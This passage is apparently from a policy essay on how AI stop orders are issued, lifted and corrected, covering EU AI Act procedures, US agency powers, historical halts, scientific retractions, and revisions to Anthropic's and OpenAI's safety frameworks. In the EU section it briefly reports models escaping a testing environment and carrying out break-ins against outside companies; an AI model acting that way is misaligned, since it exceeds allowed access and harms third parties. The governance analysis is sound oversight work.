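Miller and Leaver predict opposite mistakes because different people notice the mistakes in each case. A patient harmed by an approved drug complains, while a household that pays slightly too much for electricity usually doesn't. An AI regulator could face both problems. Before an accident, the developer would complain loudly about a stop order, and few people would notice a hazard the regulator had missed. If the official expected to be blamed for every needless stop but only one missed hazard in twenty, her cut-off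 for issuing an order would rise from 2% to about 29%. After an accident, she would have far more reason to fear lifting an order. Leaver recommends helping people on both sides to complain, publishing independent audits that identify good decisions as well as mistakes, and giving officials longer terms, but not jobs for life.

### What the European Union can stop

The EU's AI Act divides the power to stop AI between national authorities and the European Commission's AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, the finished products people use, according to EP Think Tank (2026), a publication of the European Parliament's research service. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, the office also supervises some products that developers build on their own models. But AKOS,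 the Slovenian regulator, notes that national authorities still supervise certain exceptions.

A national authority that suspects a system of endangering people first evaluates it. If the authority finds a violation, it requires the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within at most 15 working days. If the operator does not comply adequately, the authority must take provisional measures to restrict or prohibit the system, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 79*. The authority must also notify the Commission and the other member states.

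They then have three months to object. If nobody does, the law treats the measure as justified. If another country objects, or the Commission believes the measure is unlawful, the Commission investigates and decides within six months of the original notification. If it finds the measure justified, the other countries must restrict the system too; otherwise, the first country must withdraw the measure. For practices that the Act bans outright, the three-month period is cut to 30 days and the six-month period to 60.

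This gives a national authority a fairly easy way to correct a mistake, because it can withdraw the order when the Commission requires it to while still believing that its first decision was reasonable. But if nobody objects, the order stands even though nobody outside the authority had to examine it. Other governments may also keep quiet to avoid offending a neighbour, in which case three months of silence would be weak evidence that the order was sound.

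The Act also allows an authority to act against a high-risk system that complies with every rule but still endangers people. The authority doesn't have to accuse the company of breaking the law, so it could later lift its order because the danger had passed, without withdrawing an accusation.

For now, national authorities have little to enforce beyond the Act's bans and most of its transparency rules. The main rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. In Springlex's unofficial edition of the Act, the safeguard procedure also covers banned practices and some breaches of the transparency rules.

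The Commission can request the restriction or recall of a general-purpose model as the last of three steps. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the AI Office can first demand documents and then evaluate the model itself. The office can also discuss a problem with the developer before it requests any measure. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle without a formal finding that they broke the law. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance with the EU's AI rules.

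*Article 75b*, a new provision for AI systems, lets the office settle cases in a similar way. The office can reopen a case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its promise, or the company gave it incomplete or misleading information. The article on general-purpose models, in the text published by the European Commission, doesn't list grounds for reopening a case or describe how the Commission should lift a restriction. The Commission could fix both problems by writing the conditions for lifting and reopening into each decision.

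The AI Office has so far used only the mildest of its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that more than 30 companies received requests, but gives the date as 1 September. By October the office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins and had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By early December, the Commission had not announced any restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model.

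It is also unclear whether the Commission could have stopped the tests that caused those break-ins. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and nobody can recall a model that was never released. The Commission could argue that attacking an outside company goes beyond testing, or that an already released version of the model carries the same risk. Until a court or the legislature settles this, the Commission may have no clear power to order the kind of halt that developers imposed on their own training in 2026.

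Under *Article 75c*, the AI Office must send a company its preliminary findings before deciding that an AI system breaks the rules. The detailed rules for such cases were still a draft in November 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* asked for better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information. This protection matters for wrongly imposed orders as well as missed hazards, because an employee who knows that a test was faulty may be the first person able to correct the regulator.

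### What American authorities can stop

No American agency has a general power to order a developer to stop training a model or to withdraw one. Agencies do have powers in their own fields. The FDA can act against a dangerous medical device that uses AI, the road safety agency can force a recall of a car's driving software, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In a settlement the Commission announced in December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

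California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines for developers that break their own frameworks, but it doesn't include a shutdown power. In Congress, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner also proposed an AI Safety Board in September 2026. Mills reports that their bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A halt costs Corvane $4 million a day, so paying the penalty for a single violation would be cheaper than stopping. A stop order needs either a court that can enforce it or a much larger fine.

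No government has yet publicly forced a frontier developer to recall a model, so older stop orders are the best guide to how officials issue and lift them.

| What stopped | Legal basis | Condition for return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | A temporary limit on data processing under EU privacy law | New privacy notices, an age check and ways to object to the use of one's data | Returned after four weeks |
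| Cruise's driverless cars in California, October 2023 | State rules for driverless vehicles | Satisfying the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, with no set date | Owner ended the robotaxi business in December 2024 |
| Boeing 737 MAX in the United States, March 2019 | An emergency order under federal aviation law | New software, rewiring and pilot training | Cleared after 20 months |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine in the United States, April 2021 | None, since the agencies only recommended a pause | An outside committee's review of blood clots | Returned after ten days with a warning |

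### Stopping before deciding who is right

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italians' personal data. It was worried that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models, told people too little about it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the authority listed what the company had to change by the end of the month, and allowed more time for a proper age verification system. OpenAI made enough of the changes to restore the service on 28 April.

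The authority lifted its order without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. It could announce that people now had more control over their data, and OpenAI could resume service without admitting a violation, so both had good reason to finish quickly. The FDA's clinical holds work in a similar way.

Researchers could measure some of the block's harm because ChatGPT remained available in neighbouring countries. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around the block. The recovery suggests that the order soon restricted fewer people than the authority intended.

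An interim order can let an authority put off a difficult finding indefinitely. Once the service is back, few people will press for one, and an official who suspects that her order was unnecessary has good reason to leave the case unresolved. Italy's authority did eventually reach a decision, announcing a €15 million fine in December 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT had returned. A legislature could require a published conclusion within, say, six months of any interim order, even if the service has resumed.

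On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It found that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

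Cruise updated the software in 950 cars within weeks, but the accusation of dishonesty was much harder to deal with. A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that employees had tried to show officials the full video, but a poor internet connection had interfered and nobody had mentioned the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis the following month, before Cruise had recovered its driverless permits.

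The department had good reason to care about Cruise's honesty, since it relied on the company for much of its evidence. But because it put both findings in the same suspension, the return of the cars depended on trust as well as safer software. The department set no end date and kept wide discretion over when Cruise had done enough. That discretion protects officials from having to lift an order too early, but it also makes it hard to show that they are lifting it too late. A regulator could instead announce two decisions, one with technical conditions for the product and another with a deadline for investigating what the company disclosed.

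### Orders that run out

The law limits how long some urgent orders can last. In an emergency, EU privacy law lets a national authority act without the usual cooperation with other countries, but its measures can last no more than three months. An American federal court can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, normally for at most 14 days, and can extend it once for the same period if there is good cause.

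An official can let such an order expire without declaring that it was wrong. But as with any expiry clause, she may have to give reasons only for renewing it, so she can let a justified order lapse to avoid a fight with the company. The law should therefore require her to publish a short explanation whether she renews the order or lets it expire.

Deadlines can also lead to worse decisions. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter describes how investors and patient groups start pressing the FDA as a drug-review deadline approaches. The agency mainly fears criticism for missing the date. He says that doubling the penalty for lateness could quadruple the size of the error, or worse. If a regulator had to renew its order against Corvane every two weeks, it might let the order lapse at the third renewal simply because its staff were exhausted. It would help if the first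 order lasted long enough for a useful test and the official could extend it if the test was still running.

### Asking somebody else

On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, and six women had developed a rare type of blood clot after vaccination. One of them had died. The pause gave the agencies time to look for more cases and to warn doctors that a common treatment for clots could be dangerous for these patients. The recommendation was not binding, but vaccination sites across the country stopped using the vaccine.

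An outside committee that advises the CDC met the next day but wanted more evidence before voting. On 23 April, with 15 confirmed cases, it voted 10 to 4 to resume, and the agencies lifted the pause that evening with a warning about the clots. They didn't have to call the pause a mistake, because the committee had found a real hazard and concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed it. In May 2022, after identifying 60 cases and nine deaths, the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another. It withdrew the authorization in 2023 at the company's request.

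The pause probably damaged confidence in the vaccine. The polling company YouGov found that the share of Americans who considered it safe fell from 52% before the announcement to 37% afterwards. A survey later that month by KFF, a health research organization, found that 46% were confident in its safety, compared with 69% for each of the two main alternatives. Neither survey separates the effect of the pause from that of learning about the clots, which newspapers would have reported anyway. Daily vaccinations also began to fall in mid-April, but by then most of the people keenest to be vaccinated had already had a dose.

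Some of that fall in confidence was also reasonable, because the vaccine carried a risk people hadn't known about. A regulator that tried to avoid any loss of confidence would have to hide such risks. A better test of the announcement is whether people later understood how rare the clots were and trusted the agencies to report the next problem.

A committee can also spread responsibility so thinly that nobody answers for a bad decision. The agencies can cite the committee's vote, and the committee can say it only gives advice. The public 10-to-4 vote reduced this problem because the dissenters had to explain why they disagreed. An AI regulator could likewise publish each reviewer's conclusion and give its own reasons for accepting or rejecting the majority view.

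After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018, staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, issued instructions to pilots and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China and the EU soon grounded the aircraft. On 12 March the FAA said it had no basis for grounding it, but did so the next day, citing new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage.

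The new evidence was real, but foreign regulators had already acted without it. They had less reason to defend the original certification, which fits Carpenter's account of offices reluctant to revisit their own approvals. But they could have been wrong, and a regulator that simply copies others adds no information.

The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after Boeing had changed the flight-control software and the FAA had approved new pilot training. European regulators made their own assessment and allowed flights again the following January. Passenger flights in China did not resume until 2023. The separate decisions gave other countries some protection against another FAA mistake, but also kept some safe aircraft on the ground for longer.

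The FAA's conditions for returning the aircraft to service concerned only the aircraft and its pilots. The FAA could meet them without explaining why it had certified a dangerous design or kept it flying after the first crash. Investigators in Congress and a panel that included foreign regulators examined those decisions separately, and Congress changed the certification rules in December 2020. A regulator that lifts an AI stop order might need a similar outside review, because fixing the developer's model would not fix flaws in the regulator's tests.

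### When a judge decides

A court can overturn the decision of a regulator that refuses to correct itself. The regulator can then comply while still insisting that it was right, which is less embarrassing than withdrawing the decision voluntarily. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the Italian regulator's formal finding against OpenAI and the €15 million fine. The block on ChatGPT had ended almost three years earlier, and within months the regulator had obtained the privacy notices and age check it sought.

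Courts are usually too slow to save a company from a needless order that lasts a few weeks. In the EU, a company that challenges a Commission decision must normally obey it during the case unless the court suspends it. Some companies will also hesitate to sue an official who will judge their next model. A regulator should therefore not treat a lack of lawsuits as proof that its orders were sound.

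A regulator may also lift an order just before a judge can examine it. In the United States, the government removed Yonas Fikre from its No Fly List in 2016, after he had sued, and argued that this ended the case. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2024, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list for the same reasons. If a regulator lifted its order against Corvane the day before a hearing, the same principle might allow the company to continue its case. But with its model back, Corvane might decide that a ruling was not worth the legal fees.

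## Withdrawing a mistaken decision or rewriting the rule

A developer can restart a model, and a regulator can lift an order, without correcting the finding that led to the halt. Corvane's customers might get the model in June and still believe it had completed 23 of 50 break-ins unaided. Other developers might copy the threshold of 20 long after Corvane's testers had stopped believing in it. To prevent this, somebody has to announce that the finding or the rule was wrong. Scientists have made such announcements for decades, and researchers have measured some of the consequences.

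### What a retraction costs a scientist

Journals use the same kind of retraction notice for honest errors, such as a mislabelled chemical, and for misconduct, such as invented patients. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors, asks journals to state the reason for a retraction so that readers can tell the two apart, but many notices are too vague to show which it was.

Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012), in *Misconduct Accounts for the Majority of Retracted Scientific Publications*, classified 2,047 retracted biomedical and life-science papers. They attributed 67.4% to misconduct (including fraud, suspected fraud, plagiarism and duplicate publication) and only 21.3% to error. Earlier researchers had underestimated fraud, partly because they relied on misleading retraction notices. Someone who knows only that a paper was retracted can therefore reasonably suspect misconduct,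 which is hard on researchers who made an honest mistake.

*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found that after scientists had a paper retracted, their earlier papers each lost an average of 6.9% of their citations per year, compared with closely matched papers by other people. Scientists who had reported the error themselves saw no such loss.

People who report themselves may keep their reputations for reasons other than the confession, because they probably differ from those whom others expose. Fraudsters, for example, rarely turn themselves in. Suppose that readers cite a scientist's earlier work 10% less after fraud and no less after an honest error, and that fraud accounts for 70% of forced retractions and no voluntary ones. Citations would then fall by 7% on average after a forced retraction and not at all after a voluntary one. Lu and colleagues found almost exactly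 this pattern, yet in the example confessing itself has no effect. To measure the effect of confessing, researchers would have to compare scientists who made the same mistake and differed only in whether they reported it.

Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, found that citations to scientists' earlier work fell by 10% on average after a retraction. Eminent scientists lost more than others after fraud or misconduct, but the study found no evidence that eminence made a difference after honest mistakes. Similarly, a developer known for its caution can probably admit an honest mistake about as safely as any other developer, but it may lose more if people decide that it was never sincere.

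Citations also don't measure all of the damage. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2025), in *Characterizing the Effect of Retractions on Publishing Careers*, found that authors often stopped publishing after a retraction, especially if they had little experience or the retraction attracted wide attention. Those who continued had more collaborators afterwards than similar scientists without a retraction. At Corvane, the head of safety might recover from a public correction while the junior engineer who left the file on the machines looked for another career. This is another reason to describe the mistake without naming the engineer.

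### Separating a correction from an accusation

Some journals have tried to make honest corrections look different from punishments. Under retraction with replacement, a journal withdraws a paper and publishes a corrected version alongside the retraction. Medical editors allow this when an honest error changes the main results but the underlying research is sound.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* did something similar with a Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet with more than 7,000 participants. The researchers discovered that staff had not assigned all of the participants to diets at random. In June 2018 the journal retracted the paper and published a new analysis the same day, so readers learned of the mistake and its effect on the findings together. The new analysis had similar results but made more cautious claims.

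Daniele Fanelli, who studies research misconduct, proposed a more distinct category, the "self-retraction", in *Nature* in 2016. Journals would reserve it for honest errors, all of a paper's authors would sign it, and other scientists would treat it as a sign of integrity. A fraudster who feared exposure might also try to use it, so an editor would still have to ask why the authors had come forward.

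The Loss-of-Confidence Project invited psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer believed one of their own findings, without asking a journal to retract it. They had to accept responsibility for the problem, so they couldn't just report that somebody else had failed to repeat the study. Rohrer and colleagues (2021) published 13 of these statements in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*. They also surveyed 316 researchers, of whom 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. Few had said so publicly. The survey was voluntary and may have attracted people with doubts, but even if the true share is much lower, far more researchers have lost confidence in a finding than the 13 statements suggest.

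None of these reforms has become routine. Retraction with replacement has spread furthest, mainly in medicine, but remains a small fraction of all retractions, which exceeded 10,000 in 2023. Journals have not generally adopted Fanelli's category. Scientists may fear for their reputations more than they need to, since Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) found that they overestimated the damage a failed replication would do. But authors who go first still bear the risk, and most of the benefit goes to readers.

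Replacement is probably the easiest of the three for an AI developer to copy. Corvane could mark its finding of 23 as withdrawn, put the repeat score of 11 beside it and describe the file. Doing this for a rule would be harder, because no repeat test could show that a threshold of 20 was wrong.

### What Anthropic promised and what replaced it

The best-known withdrawal of an AI rule so far is Anthropic's. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the commitment to pause "perhaps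 the most notable aspect" of the policy.

The first version also had a sensible procedure for false alarms. If a test stopped training and closer analysis showed that the test was too cautious, the company would write new tests and amend the policy before continuing. It could correct a bad rule, but only after investigating, and the public would see the new text before training resumed.

Over the next two and a half years the commitment became narrower.

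| Version | When Anthropic had to stop | When it could relax the requirement | When it had to publish a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever safety procedures fell behind the models | An extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state, after consulting governments | Before putting it into practice |
| 2.2, May 2025 | When a model in training matched or exceeded one that needed stricter security, until that security was in place | When a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world | Before it took effect |
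| 3.0, February 2026 | In two situations that depend on competitors | When those situations no longer applied | On or before the day it took effect |

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the industry and said it "cannot commit to following" them alone. For itself, it introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated targets that it describes as public goals and "not hard commitments".

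A much narrower duty to delay remains, and it applies in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has the clear lead over competitors described earlier. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then delay its own work until it matches their safeguards. This second duty does not apply if even one of those competitors is careless or hides what it is doing.

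Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could not establish whether a model had definitely passed a threshold, so the thresholds did not persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for a single company to achieve, and Anthropic cited the research organization RAND's judgment that the highest level of security for models was "currently not possible". The company considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

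The company deserves some credit for drawing attention to the change and accepting the criticism. Few outsiders would have noticed if it had written a weak definition for a safety level that no model had reached, and it could have kept advertising a commitment that would never have required a pause.

But the announcement is less direct than a good retraction notice. It lists what worked, what did not and what is new, but never uses the word "pause". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the same change by saying the company had "dropped its pledge to pause". A sentence like that in the announcement would have left less room for suspicion.

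Anthropic amended the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, when version 3.4 took effect. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. It also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May, it revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Making small amendments often makes each one less embarrassing, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice one that matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, helps by listing the changes since the previous report.

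### The dispute over the rewrite

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wants people to judge each change on its merits. He worries that many people treat any loosening as dishonourable, which makes companies afraid to admit mistakes and keeps bad rules in force. He always thought of the first policy as a draft, and writes that he would have argued for a far less ambitious one if he had known how people would react to later changes. This matters to anyone who wants strong commitments, because a developer that expects punishment for every revision will promise less at the start.

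Critics answer that a promise its maker can change at will was never a commitment. A company gains trust from its staff, customers and lawmakers as soon as it promises to stop. If it can withdraw the promise shortly before keeping it would hurt the business, it has gained that trust without giving anything up. The critics can also point out that Anthropic chose to present the pause as central to its policy, and that it already knew in 2023 that it had competitors.

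Karnofsky's best reply is that Anthropic could not change the policy at will. He began pressing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. Every version had also allowed for revision, so Anthropic never claimed to have bound itself permanently, though he accepts that it is responsible for giving many people the impression that it had. He argues that waiting until a model had reached a threshold would have been worse, because a company that rewrites its rule at the last moment teaches others to drop their own rules once they become inconvenient.

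The critics' best reply is that internal difficulty does not protect anyone outside the company. Anthropic's board approved the change after consulting the Trust, and the company published the policy on 24 February 2026, the day it took effect. Karnofsky had collected private comments on a preview, but most people who had relied on the old promise learned that it was gone only after the change had taken effect. Version 2.2 had required Anthropic to publish a new text before any change took effect, but version 3.0 allows it to publish on the same day.

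Karnofsky argues more convincingly than the critics that Anthropic should have changed the rule, but they have the better argument about how it did so. If the company no longer intended to pause alone, keeping the old text would have misled everyone who relied on it. GovAI also concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment a company won't follow, though it fears that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But Karnofsky's argument didn't require the change to take effect immediately. Anthropic believed that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals continued, had "not yet arisen", so it had time to publish a draft.

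The new policy also depends on the fear of embarrassment that Karnofsky wants to reduce. He expects staff to meet the Roadmap's goals partly because the company would be embarrassed to miss them. The policy and his aim are consistent if people disapprove only of missed goals and forgive well-explained changes, but a company that misses a goal has an obvious reason to say that it reconsidered the goal.

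A little evidence suggests that achievable goals work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company set a goal of matching or beating all the participants in its public bug bounty at finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It had moderate confidence of succeeding by 1 January 2027 and finished on 6 October 2026. Finishing early may mean the goal was motivating or merely that it was easy, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

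A more important test came in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it had met its threshold for the acceleration of AI research, a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models, without waiting for the doubling to show up in current ones. Under the old policy, Karnofsky had felt great pressure not to declare a similar threshold crossed. Anthropic could declare the new one crossed without fearing an automatic halt.

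This is encouraging for Karnofsky's side, but a company selling shares also has a strong legal reason to disclose awkward facts. The filing is also a poor substitute for a public finding, because it did not name the future models or give the expected acceleration, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. METR, which had seen the unredacted August report, calculated that the report's figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal pace, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. If crossing it had triggered a halt, an assessor could easily have spent months arguing about the remaining 0.03.

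No rule required Anthropic to delay its next model for six weeks at the end of November, and critics can fairly say that it could have chosen not to. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company also plans a separate framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. That framework will give it a chance to make a more definite promise.

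### Using an escape clause instead

A developer can also keep a rule and write exceptions into it. METR, which developed the idea of responsible scaling policies with Karnofsky, proposed an escape clause of this kind in 2023. Under the clause, a developer could continue past its own limit if it believed that other developers' work posed unacceptable risks and had tried every other way to prevent them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

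Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a gentler version. If a rival was about to create a serious risk without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would be adding little to the danger. It would then acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and press the American government to act. These terms were in a footnote, which may explain why so many readers remembered only the promise to pause.

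OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

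A company that invokes one of these clauses can blame the rival instead of admitting that its rule was mistaken. The written rule also remains as a standard that the company is openly failing to meet. Rewriting the rule removes that standard, and after a few years people may forget that the rule was once stricter.

METR's clause requires the company to declare its own work unsafe to gain this advantage. Few chief executives would sign such a declaration, especially shortly before a stock-market listing. They might instead find reasons why the threshold had not been met. OpenAI's version is easier to invoke honestly, but a company could also invoke it too readily, because it would have to judge a competitor's unpublished safeguards and would profit from judging them harshly.

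Karnofsky now thinks METR's wording relied too much on tests that would make the danger obvious to everyone. He expects that if a developer makes an announcement under the clause while in the grey zone described earlier, it will alarm nobody and other companies will learn that they can discard commitments. He may be right about the public's reaction, but other companies will learn the same lesson from a rewrite unless the developer explains it very well.

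If Corvane's threshold of 20 is sound but a reckless rival has made it hard to keep, an escape clause lets the company say so and return to the rule if the rival becomes more careful. If the threshold was wrong from the start, Corvane should rewrite the rule, because invoking the escape clause would mislead people about the reason for the change. An escape clause should have an expiry date so that a company can't use a temporary exception to avoid admitting a permanent change of mind.

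### Rewriting a rule as a model reaches it

On 18 August 2026, eleven days after restricting Astra, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company said its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the document, most of which dated from 2023.

This is close to the last-moment change that Karnofsky wanted to avoid. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, which could have meant a halt under the existing framework. People write thresholds for models that don't exist yet, and a company learns a great deal when a real one arrives, so it is best able to improve the rule at the same time that it has the strongest motive to weaken it.

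OpenAI handled some of this well. It announced the rewrite in advance and tightened its practices in the meantime, with more monitoring and earlier security checks, while a significant number of research workloads stayed on hold. A company trying to escape its rule would probably not have added restrictions then. But outsiders can't comment on a text they haven't seen, so early notice is much more useful when it includes a draft.

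### What California requires

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

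The law therefore requires a developer to give a reason for weakening its framework, but the reason does not have to be good. The developer can make the change without anyone's permission and use the weaker version immediately. Read literally, the text would let it change a rule on the first of the month, act under the new rule on the second and explain the change on the thirtieth. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about the cost of six hours of Corvane's halt.

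The rule may not apply to a company's best-known promises. Anthropic deals with the California law in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This separation lets a company experiment with a voluntary policy more ambitious than the law without creating legal duties. But the public could easily assume that the law covers the Responsible Scaling Policy, when it may cover only the lesser-known compliance framework.

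American federal agencies have to do more when they change a regulation. They usually publish a proposal, invite comments, explain the final rule and wait at least 30 days before it takes effect. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons, but does not have to prove that its new policy is better than the old one. It must explain the change in more detail if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

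However, the 30-day wait does not apply to a rule that relieves a restriction. Congress wanted to give businesses time to comply with new burdens, and relieving a restriction imposes none. For AI, the people who need time are those the restriction protected, so a developer should wait longest before loosening a rule and can tighten one at once.

### A procedure for changing a rule

Suppose Corvane's testers decide after the March halt that 20 break-ins was the wrong threshold, because models scoring below 30 fail against properly defended networks. They may well be right, but if the model scored 24 on the repeat test, raising the threshold to 30 would also end the halt and please the customer who wants the model in June.

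Corvane should publish the proposed text and label it as weaker, stronger or a clarification. It should choose the label with a test that is hard to manipulate, such as whether the new rule would allow anything that the old one would have stopped. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the set of insiders that its ASL-3 security had to stop and described the change as minor. Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. The company argued that theft by employees added little to the dangers the standard addressed, and it may have been right, but the change weakened the rule by the proposed test.

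Clarifications are harder to classify. When Anthropic explained in April 2026 that its research threshold referred to the pace of AI progress and not to researchers' productivity, it settled a real ambiguity. But a reader who thought the threshold referred to productivity would have expected it to apply sooner. Corvane could treat a clarification as a weakening whenever a reasonable reader might have relied on the stricter meaning.

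The company should then give its reasons under separate headings for what it has learned, what it got wrong at the start, and what has become too expensive. Most changes involve more than one. A company that has to fill in the third heading will find it harder to present a commercial decision as a scientific one. If it leaves that heading blank, employees who know that expense was a reason can object.

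A company that rewrites its rule should keep the old text online, marked as withdrawn, with a comparison that highlights every change. Anthropic already keeps its old policies online and publishes such comparisons for most amendments. It lists none for version 3.0, where readers needed one most, though the two documents differ so much that a comparison might have highlighted almost everything. For a rewrite that extensive, a table showing what became of each old promise would be more useful.

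Leaving the old text in view is not enough to stop people from relying on it. Hsiao and Schneider (2021) found in *Continued Use of Retracted Papers* that only 5.4% of passages citing biomedical papers after their retraction acknowledged the retraction. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and lawmakers later drew on the same ideas. A developer that concludes its rule was dangerous, and not merely inconvenient, should therefore contact those who copied it.

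Outside comment would let people who relied on the old rule object before the company drops it. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, found that American agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but found no such effect for other groups. Corvane's customers would probably write the longest comments. The company could ask safety researchers and former staff to comment, and publish its answers to the main objections, including those it rejects.

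| Step | Evidence behind it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a draft | Long use by American agencies | Whether it leads to better AI rules |
| Give reasons | Experiments in which an explanation reduced the penalty for changing position | Whether audiences can tell true reasons from false ones |
| Keep the old text visible | Hsiao and Schneider's finding that people overlook retractions | Whether marking the text and contacting those who copied it would help |
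| Invite outside comment | Yackee and Yackee's finding that agencies respond to business comments | Whether a developer would listen to anyone else |
| Delay a weaker rule | None from AI developers, only reasoning about their incentives | How long the delay should be |

The delay before a new threshold takes effect has the least evidence behind it, but it best answers the critics. If Corvane could raise its threshold overnight, a promise to halt at 20 would hardly bind it when the repeat test came back at 24. If the new threshold took effect 30 days later and the halt had only 20 days left to run, rewriting the rule would not bring the model back any sooner, so the company would have less reason to propose a change merely to escape the halt.

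A fixed delay can be expensive, however. Suppose one proposed weakening in ten is a bad idea, and that a bad one adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a $5.6 billion disaster. The average proposal then carries an expected loss of:

0.1 × 0.05 × $5.6 billion = $28 million

If outside comment stopped half of the bad proposals, it would save $14 million per proposal. When nothing is halted, a month's wait costs very little, so the saving is well worth it. During a halt, the same month would cost Corvane $120 million.

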